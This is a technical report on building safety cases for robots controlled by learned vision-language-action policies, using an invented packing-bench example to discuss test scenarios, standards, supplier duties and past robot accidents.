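# Safety cases for robots with learned behaviour: choosing test scenarios and finding edge cases

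## What is a learned robot policy, and why is it hard to test?

A learned robot policy is a trained neural network that turns camera images, other sensor readings and often an instruction into robot movements. It replaces the program an engineer would otherwise write to tell a robot arm where to go and when to close its gripper. Learned policies can cope with crumpled bags and jumbled goods, for which rules are hard to write, but nobody can look up in advance what the robot will do in a given situation. An organisation that wants such a robot to work near its staff has to find out by testing. Because it cannot test every situation, the choice of tests matters as much as their number. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

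### How engineers train a policy

Most policies start with imitation. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Engineers then adjust the network's parameters until its output for each recorded image comes close to the movement the person made. Researchers call this basic method behaviour cloning.

The leading type of learned policy is now the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes instructions in ordinary language. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a VLA into a perception module, a "brain" that combines camera input with the instruction, and an action module that issues motor commands. The first VLA, RT-2, appeared in 2023. Most recent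 VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), and one well-known model, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data.

A factory usually takes a ready-made VLA and adapts it. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team did this at a Siemens plant in Erlangen, Germany. One robot arm had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and slip it into a carton, and a second arm pushed in whatever stuck out. The team recorded 2,535 demonstrations over about ten hours, starting with thin piles and neatly settled bags and working up to full disorder. They also added light panels to keep the lighting constant and fixtures to hold the carton and the bin in place. The success rate still fell short of expectations. Of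 the failed attempts in the two trials with full disorder, 65% left accessories on top of the product, and in 23% the robot took more than one bag.

Reinforcement learning, the other main method, lets the robot try the task and makes the actions that lead to a good result more likely. Kadam and Parsa describe a recent version, RECAP, which estimates how much better than expected each action turned out and trains the policy on that estimate. It uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts. On its hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. A buyer should ask what counted as a good result. If the scoring included speed and completed tasks but not near misses, the policy was not trained to avoid near misses.

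### The closed loop

A policy runs in a closed loop. The cameras take a picture, the network computes a movement, the arm carries it out, and the movement changes the scene in the next picture. Large VLAs complete this cycle only a few times a second, too slowly for smooth motion, so most of those that handle objects output a "chunk", a short run of future movements. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a single desktop graphics card, and it can command the arm up to 50 times a second. Chunks have a drawback near people, because a hand that enters the scene after the network has computed a chunk doesn't change the movements in that chunk.

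Most VLAs also act on their current inputs alone, with no record of earlier ones. In Erlangen, this meant the robot couldn't shake the bag until its contents settled, as human packers do. Zhu and colleagues had to rely on gravity to settle the contents while the arm lifted the bag.

The loop lets small errors grow. A slightly crooked grasp leaves the bag hanging at an angle that few demonstrations contain, so the next movement is likely to be a little worse, and the one after that worse still. The Siemens team saw poor grasps lead to failed insertions in this way. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) dates the discovery of such compounding errors to 1988, when imitation learning was beginning.

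Suppose a policy has a chance ε of making a wrong movement at each step of a task with H steps. If it recovers immediately from each error, it makes εH wrong movements per run on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first error is also wrong, and the average rises to about εH²/2. If ε is 0.001 and H is 100, these averages are 0.1 and about 5. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert further questions.

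That proof concerns tasks with a finite number of possible situations. A robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, and the worst case for such tasks is more severe. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if disturbances to the machine die away by themselves. Their proof uses two machines that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose corrections stabilise that machine but would destabilise the other, so an imitator that copies the corrections faithfully will destabilise one of the two.

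The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to their inputs and involve no randomness beyond simple added noise. In simulation, policies that sample their movements from a richer distribution accumulated less error, and using chunks reduced it further. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations also help. Since today's VLAs commonly use both sampling and chunks, the exponential result shows what can happen but does not predict how a particular packing robot will perform. A buyer should still not accept a supplier's report that its network reproduces recorded demonstrations almost perfectly as sufficient evidence, because the robot may drift badly over a whole task. The only direct test is to run the robot through complete tasks in the closed loop.

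### Why reading the code does not help

An engineer can read a conventional robot's program. If it contains ten yes-or-no checks, such as whether the gripper is closed or the light curtain is clear, there are at most 1,024 combinations of answers, and a tester can try them all. Real programs are more complicated, particularly when they involve cameras or timing, but someone wrote each branch for a reason, and an engineer can find it in the code.

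A neural network has no such branches. Its files contain billions of numbers, and none of them stands for "scissors" or "hand". A tester also cannot try every input. For a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per colour, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, but no one has a list of the ones that matter.

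Similar inputs can also produce different actions. Suppose half the demonstrators gripped a jar by the lid and half by the body. The policy may then score the two grasps almost equally, so a shadow or turning the jar by a few degrees can change which one it selects. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes current VLAs as highly sensitive to an object's shape, position and appearance, to lighting, to the wording of the instruction and to irrelevant features of the scene. Agia adds that designers may be unable to foresee the resulting failures.

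The same set-up can produce different results from one run to the next. Many policies start each chunk from random numbers and refine them into a movement, so a new draw can give a different grasp. If the draw for one chunk steers the arm to the left of a jar and the draw for the next steers it to the right, the arm may hit the jar. A tester can sometimes fix the random numbers, but friction, camera noise and the jar's exact position will still vary slightly, so one successful run doesn't show that the policy will succeed again.

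Updating a learned policy is hard for a related reason. A programmer who corrects the routine for jars can usually show that the routine for sponges is unchanged. A network uses the same parameters for both, so further training on jars may change how it handles sponges, scissors and everything else. Kadam and Parsa report that when developers build a VLA by attaching an untrained action module to a model that already understands images and text, training can damage that understanding, and developers now use special training methods to protect it. Retraining only a small set of added parameters does not remove the problem, because those parameters normally act on every input too.

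### Where learned policies are at work

In July 2026 the Warsaw company Nomagic said it had put a VLA into paying customers' live warehouses. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model roughly halved the human interventions caused by the robots. These interventions happen when a robot stalls and needs help, so the figure measures productivity and gives little information about danger.

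Humanoid robots get more attention. Agility Robotics unveiled its Digit 5 in September 2026. Unlike earlier Digits, it is designed to work near people without barriers. By then the company had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation and was active at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Nearly all of those hours presumably come from robots behind barriers, so they are weak evidence about a robot at a shared bench. It is also unclear how much of Digit's movement comes from a learned policy. BMW used Figure 02 humanoids for 11 months to load sheet-metal parts in South Carolina. Sellers (2026) points out in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that each such deployment covers one task in one controlled area. Larger deployments are still only planned. The logistics firm GXO and the robot maker Apptronik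 aim to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Neither figure separates robots with learned control from those with programmed control, and the humanoid count excludes bench-mounted pairs of arms, which many users will encounter first.

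### A packing bench as the running example

The example from here on is an invented robot of that kind, with illustrative numbers. Its user, meaning the organisation that puts the robot to work at its own site, is an online retailer of household goods. The robot has two arms on a bench 2.4 metres long, a camera above the bench and another on each wrist, and is controlled by a VLA. For each order, it receives a line of text such as "pack two glass jars and one pair of scissors", takes the goods from a tray, places them in a carton with paper padding and slides the carton to the right, where a worker checks it, tapes it and sends it off. The robot and the worker share a hand-over area 60 centimetres wide, and the worker sometimes reaches further in to straighten a carton.

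The retailer has written down an operating domain, the stated conditions under which the robot is to work:

- **Goods:** 40 listed products of up to 2 kilograms each, all undamaged. They include glass jars and household scissors with a cardboard sleeve over the blades.
- **Place:** one indoor bench, three carton sizes, and lighting between 300 and 750 lux (lux measures the light that falls on a surface).
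- **People:** one trained adult at the right-hand end of the bench. Visitors and second workers must stay outside a marked line.
- **Instructions:** English order lines in a fixed format, straight from the order system.

Broken glass, unlisted goods and scissors without their sleeve are outside the domain but can still turn up on the bench. The domain describes what the retailer intends, so some of the tests must cover what happens when conditions fall outside it.

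Harm, hazard and risk have separate meanings in safety work. *Harm* is injury to people, or damage to health or property, such as a cut on the worker's hand. A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm. An arm that swings bare scissor blades through the hand-over area is a hazard even when nobody is standing there. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Dropping a sponge may happen far more often than swinging a blade and still carry less risk, because any harm would be less severe.

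A *scenario* describes a test situation at one of three levels of detail, which engineers who work on automated driving call functional, logical and concrete.

| Level | Example at the packing bench |
|---|---|
| In words (functional) | The worker reaches for a carton while the robot is carrying scissors. |
| As ranges (logical) | The hand comes within 10 to 60 cm of the gripper at 0.2 to 1.6 metres per second, in light of 300 to 750 lux. |
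| As exact values (concrete) | The hand comes within 25 cm of the gripper at 1.0 metre per second, in light of 500 lux. |

A *trial* is one run of the policy, from start to finish, in one exact set-up. A supervisor can use the one-sentence description to discuss the set-up with the worker, and a tester can use the exact values to recreate it later.

An *edge case* is a rare situation, often at the limit of the operating domain, that may expose behaviour ordinary tests miss. For example, two jars might stand so close together that they look like one wide jar, though the robot may still handle them correctly. A *triggering condition* is a specific combination of circumstances that makes the system behave dangerously even though nothing is broken. For example, low sun might fall on those two jars while the worker's sleeve is behind them, causing the gripper to close on the sleeve. A search for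 faulty parts would not find the cause, because every camera and motor is working.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it now encounters. The retailer might switch from matt to glossy cartons. Zhu and colleagues suspected a subtler case in their own training data. To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, an operator steered it into a failed position and then out again, but the positions that operators choose may differ from those the policy reaches by itself. A shift can also happen within the operating domain. The retailer's list includes "glass jar", so it covers a jar with a green label, but that jar is new to the policy if every jar in the demonstrations had a white one.

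## What must the safety case contain, and who supplies each part?

Standards or regulations require safety cases in industries including nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The format also suits a robot with a learned policy, but some of the traditional reasoning does not apply. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional safety cases depend on predictable systems, in which the same inputs give the same outputs and engineers understand how each component behaves. Neither condition holds for the packing robot's policy, so its safety case relies more on tests and on the explanation of why those tests are enough.

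### The parts of a safety case

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the gripper keeps hold of a jar when the power fails". The *context* specifies what the claim covers, in this case which gripper, jars and software version. *Evidence* is a record that somebody can check, such as the results of 200 deliberate power cuts with four kinds of jar (illustrative numbers). The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, including why tests with those four kinds are informative about the other kinds on the product list. An *assumption* is a claim that the author accepts without support, such as "the maintenance team replaces worn gripper pads every month". A folder of test reports contains evidence but usually lacks the argument.

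Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes and arrows. A rectangle holds a claim, or "goal". A parallelogram holds the strategy for splitting a claim into smaller ones, and a circle points to a piece of evidence. Context goes in a rounded box, while assumptions and justifications go in ovals marked A and J. A small diamond under a claim means that nobody has worked out its support yet, so a buyer should look for these diamonds first.

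Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a similar notation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used it to write safety-case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They note that a top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. The safety case's author therefore has to break it down until a test, a calculation or an inspection can settle each of the lowest claims.

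### An argument for the packing bench

The retailer's top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe at this bench for as long as it stays in use. The claim's context includes the exact version of the policy, the operating domain and a definition of "acceptably safe". The retailer defines it as causing fewer injuries than manual packing, and none more serious. Manual packing has caused two cuts needing treatment at this bench in five years (illustrative numbers). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists the performance of an existing system among the sources for such a criterion, along with existing standards and the views of experts and users.

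The first split separates work inside the operating domain from what happens outside it. Below that, each claim covers one way somebody could get hurt. A real case would have many more claims than these six.

| Operating domain | Claim | Main evidence | Trials of the policy needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | An arm with an empty gripper cannot injure the worker on contact, whatever the policy commands. | Certificates for the speed and force limits; contact forces measured at the bench | No |
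| Inside | The robot carries sleeved scissors closed, with the tips pointing away from the worker. | Trials with scissors | Yes |
| Inside | The robot does not drop or crack glass jars. | Trials with jars | Yes |
| Outside | Both arms stop before a visitor who crosses the marked line can reach them. | Certificate for the scanner; measured stopping distances | No |
| Outside | The robot leaves broken glass and unsleeved scissors where they are and alerts the worker. | Trials with those objects | Yes |
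| Both | After any stop, the grippers keep hold of their load. | Power cuts while the robot holds each kind of product | Partly, because the policy chooses the grip |

A good test result is not enough to establish the scissors claim. Paterson and colleagues provide an argument pattern for verifying a learned component, which also requires that the test situations be sufficient to check what the requirement is meant to achieve, that the test platform resemble the one used in service, and that the verification be independent of development.

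Suppose the robot completes 300 scissors trials (an illustrative number) without pointing the tips at the worker. The retailer then has to explain why the chosen positions, lighting and hand movements represent the work at the bench, and show that the trials used the policy version, cameras and computer that will go into service. Someone other than the supplier should choose the set-ups and keep them secret until the trials are over, because the supplier could otherwise train the policy on them. If the trials took place on the supplier's own, more brightly lit bench, the result may be accurate but the claim still lacks support.

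### Guidance for the learned component

The University of York's Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a process for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. In the first two of its six stages, the team identifies which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model, then turns them into requirements that it can measure on the model. The next three stages cover data, training and verification. In the last stage, the team checks that the model still meets its requirements once it is part of the finished machine. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an automatic emergency brake for cars, reports that the whole process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

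The second stage is the hardest to transfer to a robot arm. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, a car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. The model must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. A person can check this by drawing the correct box on a photograph and comparing the two, but nobody can specify one correct movement for picking up a jar, because many grasps are acceptable and each movement changes what the cameras see next. Requirements for a robot policy therefore have to describe what happens over a complete run, such as where the scissor tips point between the tray and the carton.

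AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples and carry out perception or prediction. Paterson and colleagues did not write it primarily for generative models such as large language models, and they list its extension to reinforcement learning as future work. One team has already applied it to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis patients. The early stages were again the difficult ones, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define the unsafe treatments together.

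Several AMLAS practices apply readily to a VLA. Every requirement on the policy should trace back to a hazard, and engineers should repeat the safety tests on the hardware that will go into service. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters at lower precision, which may make the model perform worse. A VLA supplier might compress a network in the same way to fit it onto the computer under a packing bench.

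### Guidance for the whole robot

A safe model is only one part of a safe installation. York's companion document, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole system in eight stages. The packing-bench argument's split between operation inside and outside the domain comes from SACE. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues include operation outside the domain because a system will sometimes leave its intended conditions, and people still need protection when it does.

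They also warn against describing the domain too coarsely. If the description for an office robot mentions "doors" but not their material, the team may overlook glass doors that a laser scanner cannot detect. If the description for a shuttle bus mentions only "people", it doesn't distinguish adults from children. At the packing bench, "scissors with a cardboard sleeve" may also be too coarse, because a loose sleeve can slide off in the gripper.

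SACE describes each hazardous scenario as a combination of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. For example, the robot is carrying scissors to the carton, the worker's hand is in the hand-over area, and the robot keeps moving. A VLA has no separate step at which it decides to keep moving, but an analyst can still list the arm's possible observable actions (continue, slow down, stop, retreat) and ask which would be dangerous. Hazard analysis determines which scenarios to examine first.

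The guidance covers only the work done before a system enters service and does not cover several autonomous systems working together, so users must fill these gaps themselves. They must also supply a definition of "sufficiently safe", which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues call extremely challenging to produce.

### Instructions in ordinary language

A person can instruct a VLA to do something dangerous, a hazard that neither York process addresses directly. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives two argument patterns for cars that take spoken or written instructions. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation, such as an intersection, a lane change or reversing.

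To fill in the patterns, Yu and colleagues extended the usual automotive hazard analysis, which lists only dangerous events, with a list of "safe events" in which the car should obey instructions. They then used nine driving situations to build a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA that drives in a simulator. The case study shows how to construct the argument, but it is far from showing that a real machine reliably rejects dangerous instructions. They leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions, and conflicts between sensors, to future work.

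The most useful part for a robot arm is the pairing of the two claims, because a robot could pass any test of rejection by refusing every order, or any test of acceptance by obeying every order. At the packing bench, the order system sends instructions in a fixed format, so an openly dangerous order is unlikely, but a harmless-sounding order can still be dangerous because of the scene. "Pack one pair of scissors" is safe when the scissors have their sleeve on and unsafe when it is missing. The retailer should therefore test the same order line with both kinds of scissors and expect the robot to pack the sleeved pair and leave the unsleeved pair.

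The driving patterns apply less well to what happens after a refusal. A robot arm that stops with a jar in its gripper has to keep holding the jar. A humanoid that loses power may fall on somebody, and EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* reports that two-legged robots can weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kilograms). The safety case for a humanoid therefore needs a separate branch, not required for the bench-mounted robot, showing that the humanoid can reach a stable position after a fault, including a loss of power.

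### Can the case rest on safety functions alone?

Safety specialists disagree about how much of the safety case may depend on the learned policy's behaviour. EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, takes the strict position that none of it should. It says an AI system can improve a robot's routes and movements, but the system that stops the robot before it reaches a worker must be independent and follow defined, verifiable logic. This report calls such protections *safety functions*. Engineers build these functions, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, to a rated reliability and keep them separate from the learned policy.

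Engineers express that reliability as a performance level. Under the standard ISO 13849-1, level d allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A million hours is 114 years, so no test campaign at a packing bench could demonstrate comparable reliability for a learned policy. This is a strong argument for using safety functions, rather than the learned policy, to protect the worker from collisions.

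On the other side, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford doubt that collisions are the only problem, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Alexander Robey, the first author of their paper, says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks. George Pappas, its senior author, gives an example where this is not enough: pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The arm might move at the same speed in both cases, so a function that measures only speed could not distinguish them. The researchers want explicit rules for the AI system, safety checks at several stages and training data that includes safety.

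An accident that EHS Today describes supports both positions. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers received treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. EHS Today concludes that a site assessment would have caught the gap. That may well be right, since an assessment could have led the site to keep such cans away from the robot. But the magazine also reports that the robot did exactly what its designers intended and that the safety system had never accounted for what the robot was carrying, so a more reliable stop function would have made no difference.

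The disagreement is easier to settle if the retailer checks, for each claim, what the safety function measures. A scanner detects when somebody crosses a line, so it can support the claim about visitors without any trials of the policy. A force limit can support the claim about an empty gripper, but it does not make scissors safe, because a blade concentrates the force on a small area. For illustration, a force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 50 newtons per square centimetre when spread over one square centimetre, but 5,000 at a blade tip of a hundredth of a square centimetre. Neither the scanner nor the force limit can detect a poor grip on a jar.

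The retailer can still reduce the number of claims that depend on the policy. It could take scissors off the product list, which would leave only the pair that arrives by mistake. It could also add a safety function that stops both arms whenever a hand is in the hand-over area. This would slow packing, but it would protect the worker from moving blades there however the policy holds the scissors. The policy would still determine how the scissors lie in the carton when the worker reaches in to straighten the padding, so the claim about that step would need trials. A raised edge on the bench could make a dropped jar less dangerous by keeping glass fragments away from the worker's legs.

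The claims that remain after such changes are the ones for which the policy needs testing. The strict position is wrong if it means that no claims ever remain. The researchers' remedies also have a weakness, because written rules and safer training data only change what a learned system tends to do, and nobody can assign a performance level to that tendency. A claim that rests on trials of the policy is therefore acceptable only if an occasional failure would be tolerable or something else limits the harm.

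Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* proposes an intermediate solution, in which protective zones grow and shrink with the robot's capabilities and the movement of nearby objects. This could allow faster work than a fixed zone, but somebody must then show, as a new claim in the safety case, that the system always sizes the zone correctly. If a learned model sets the size, the retailer again relies on a learned model for collision protection.

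The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires the manufacturer to involve an independent assessment body if a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A conventional scanner does not fall into this category, even when the arm beside it runs a VLA.

More generally, the regulation prohibits control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and requires that it be possible to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the behaviour is intended to evolve. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term includes a policy whose parameters stay fixed after training. A buyer in the EU should ask the supplier which interpretation it has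 adopted and why.

### Supplier, integrator and user

In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, Part 1 covers the robot and applies to its manufacturer. Part 2 covers the installation and applies to the *integrator*, the firm that combines the robot, its tools and its safeguards into a working system. Neither part sets requirements for the user.

The United States has added a third part to the standard, covering user requirements. According to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026), the Association for Advancing Automation (A3) adopted the two international parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 and developed the third with Canadian experts. The third part, ANSI/A3 R15.06-3-2025, was approved in October 2025. It covers safe operation, risk assessment and the protection of staff, according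 to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Users elsewhere have duties under their own workplace law, but they can use the American document as a checklist.

ANSI also reports that the new edition replaces "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". At the packing bench, an arm that is safe beside a worker while it packs sponges may not be safe while it packs scissors, so a supplier's assurance that the robot itself is "collaborative" cannot support the retailer's top claim.

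The eight SACE stages are a practical way to divide the work. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues wrote them for engineers, developers and reviewers, but did not assign them to particular firms. For a purchased robot, the following division would be reasonable.

| SACE stage | Example at the packing bench | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | Products, lighting, people and tasks | User, within limits stated by the supplier |
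| Hazardous scenarios | A hand enters while the robot carries scissors | Integrator and user, with the bench worker |
| Safe operating concept | "No load enters the hand-over area while a hand is there" | Integrator |
| Safety requirements | A stopping distance for the scanner; a blade direction for the policy | Integrator, with the supplier for the policy |
| Design | Position of the scanner; shape of the gripper pads | Integrator and supplier |
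| Hazardous failures | A dirty lens; a computer that stops responding | Supplier for the robot, integrator for the installation |
| Operation outside the context | Broken glass, a visitor, a failed lamp | Integrator for the robot's response, user for staff procedures |
| Verification | Tests of parts, then trials at the finished bench | All three; the user decides whether to accept the result |

The retailer cannot delegate the first row, because only the retailer knows that its scissors supplier changes the sleeve every spring or that temporary staff work at the bench in December. If one firm builds the arms and another trains the policy, the contract should state which of them is responsible for the combined behaviour.

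Buyers of humanoids have less to rely on, because the relevant standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft under consultation in June 2026, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether they have legs or wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will apply only to the robot, and a second part will deal with integration. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, gives May 2025 as the standard's publication date, which ISO's listing contradicts. A supplier that advertises compliance with ISO 25785-1 may therefore mean compliance with a draft that can still change.

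ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots, and ISO refers readers to it for mobile robots outside industry. Kolhar reports that it was updated in 2025 but says it predates modern foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build VLAs on. Kolhar is wrong about the other standard, so a buyer should check with ISO which edition is in force. The relevant standard for the packing bench is ISO 10218.

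### What to ask the supplier

A retailer needs certain facts from the supplier that it cannot find out at its own bench. It should request them before signing the contract, while it can still choose another robot:

- the exact version of the policy, the software and the computer that runs them, and how much notice the supplier will give before changing any of them
- the products, lighting and human activity for which the supplier has evidence, and every type of dangerous behaviour it has seen so far
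- a description of the robot data used in training, including whether people's hands appear in it and whether it contains recoveries from mistakes
- the set-up and result of every test trial, including failed and discarded ones, and who chose the set-ups
- proof that the tests used the same compressed or uncompressed network that the retailer will receive
- the performance level of each safety function, the conditions attached to its certificate, and any camera, computer or power supply it shares with the policy
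- what the arms and grippers do when the policy is wrong, stops responding or loses power
- the evidence that the policy refuses dangerous orders and carries out safe ones
- every assumption about the site, including the training that workers need at the start and that later recruits will need

Lee and colleagues observe that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update outside the system owner's control. After an update, the retailer's safety case may then describe an earlier version of the robot rather than the one in use.

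Some suppliers will treat their training data as a trade secret. The retailer should then mark the claim that depends on that data as undeveloped and plan more trials of its own in that area. For example, if the supplier will not reveal whether hands appeared in the training data, the retailer should assume that they did not.

### Recording doubts

The best-known criticism of safety cases concerns the people who write them. An RAF Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They missed the fire hazard that destroyed it. A robot supplier that cites thousands of hours without an accident, most of them with the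 robot behind a barrier, encourages the same mistake.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists it among the published criticisms of safety cases, along with their failure to express confidence and uncertainty. The format encourages this bias because an author who starts from the claim "the robot is acceptably safe" and has to fill the boxes underneath will naturally look for documents that support it.

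Bloomfield and colleagues respond by making doubts part of the case. They use the term "defeater" for a reason a claim might not hold, and distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in which the scissors turned round in the gripper and pointed at the worker. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, such as every trial having used new scissors with stiff sleeves. The person writing the safety case records each doubt in the diagram beside the claim it applies to, and keeps it there until a test, a design change or a better argument resolves it.

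This helps only if people record the doubts they cannot yet answer. A team that wants its robot approved could fill the diagram with easy objections and answer them all. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a separate source of doubt and suggest developing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. The retailer should give that job to someone who gains nothing from the robot's approval, and should also involve the person who will work beside the robot. No settled method exists for turning the remaining doubts into a single degree of confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic and expect many judgements to be qualitative.

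The worker at the packing bench might object that the cardboard sleeves soften and slip in damp weather. The retailer would record this objection against the claim about sleeved scissors, run trials with softened sleeves, and keep the robot away from scissors until the results were available.

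## Which situations should be tested first?

Four of the six claims in the packing-bench safety case need trials of the policy, but none describes a situation that a tester could set up. For example, "The robot does not drop or crack glass jars" covers every kind of jar, carton size and light level at the bench. The retailer has to turn the claims into scenarios and then put the scenarios in order, because it can test only some of them. It can look for scenarios in people's tasks, in past accidents and in the ways the robot could misbehave.

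### Every task and every person

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes task-based risk assessment for robots in its *Technical Manual*. A team that includes the affected workers goes through seven steps:

1. Define the intended use, including unusual sequences and foreseeable misuse.
2. List every task that anyone performs in or near the robot's space.
3. Identify the hazards of each task.
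4. Estimate the risk of each combination of task and hazard.
5. Choose measures to reduce that risk.
6. Check that the measures match the risk.
7. Record the result, train the workers and watch whether the measures work in practice.

The estimate in step 4 depends on how severe the injury could be, how often or how long someone is exposed, and whether they could notice and avoid the danger. The method comes from an industry report, TR R15.306, which OSHA lists as guidance, not regulation. The manual refers to the 2012 edition of the US robot standard, so a user should check the details against the 2025 edition.

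The list of tasks has to go well beyond packing. OSHA gives the example of a lamp above the robot: whoever changes it works in the robot's space, although the job has nothing to do with the robot. At the packing bench, the list would include at least these people:

- the bench worker, who tapes cartons but also clears jams and picks up dropped goods
- the cleaner, who wipes the bench every evening
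- the technician, who replaces gripper pads and cleans camera lenses
- the supplier's engineer, who installs a new version of the policy and watches the first runs from close by
- the warehouse worker who refills the tray

The last entry reveals a gap. The retailer's operating domain allows one person at the bench, but somebody else has to bring the goods.

A learned policy makes these side tasks more important. OSHA notes that a robot's pattern of movement is predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. A cleaner who leans over a conventional robot's bench may get in the robot's way but usually doesn't change its path. At the packing bench, the cleaner also appears in the policy's camera images, which can change what the arms do. A spray bottle in the cleaner's hand may look like one of the 40 listed products, and the demonstrations probably don't show anyone cleaning.

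Technicians can prevent the policy from moving anything by switching off the power and locking the switch, a procedure called lockout. This protects someone changing gripper pads, but not people doing jobs with the power on, such as freeing a jammed carton or watching a test run.

### What accident records add

Studies in Sweden and Japan, which OSHA summarises, found that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, such as during programming, testing and repair. In June 2016, for example, a 20-year-old worker in Alabama entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault after the assembly line had stopped. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016). In March 2018, a worker who had adjusted a sensor asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. After two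 successful cycles, the worker stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the arm came down on the worker's head, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which is based on an OSHA file.

Interlocked doors are meant to keep a robot still while someone is inside, but they did not prevent two other accidents. In 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the arm ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old in December 2024. Sensors at the entrance had stopped the robot when the 18-year-old went in to clean another sensor, but a coworker who didn't know anyone was inside reset the machine from the control panel.

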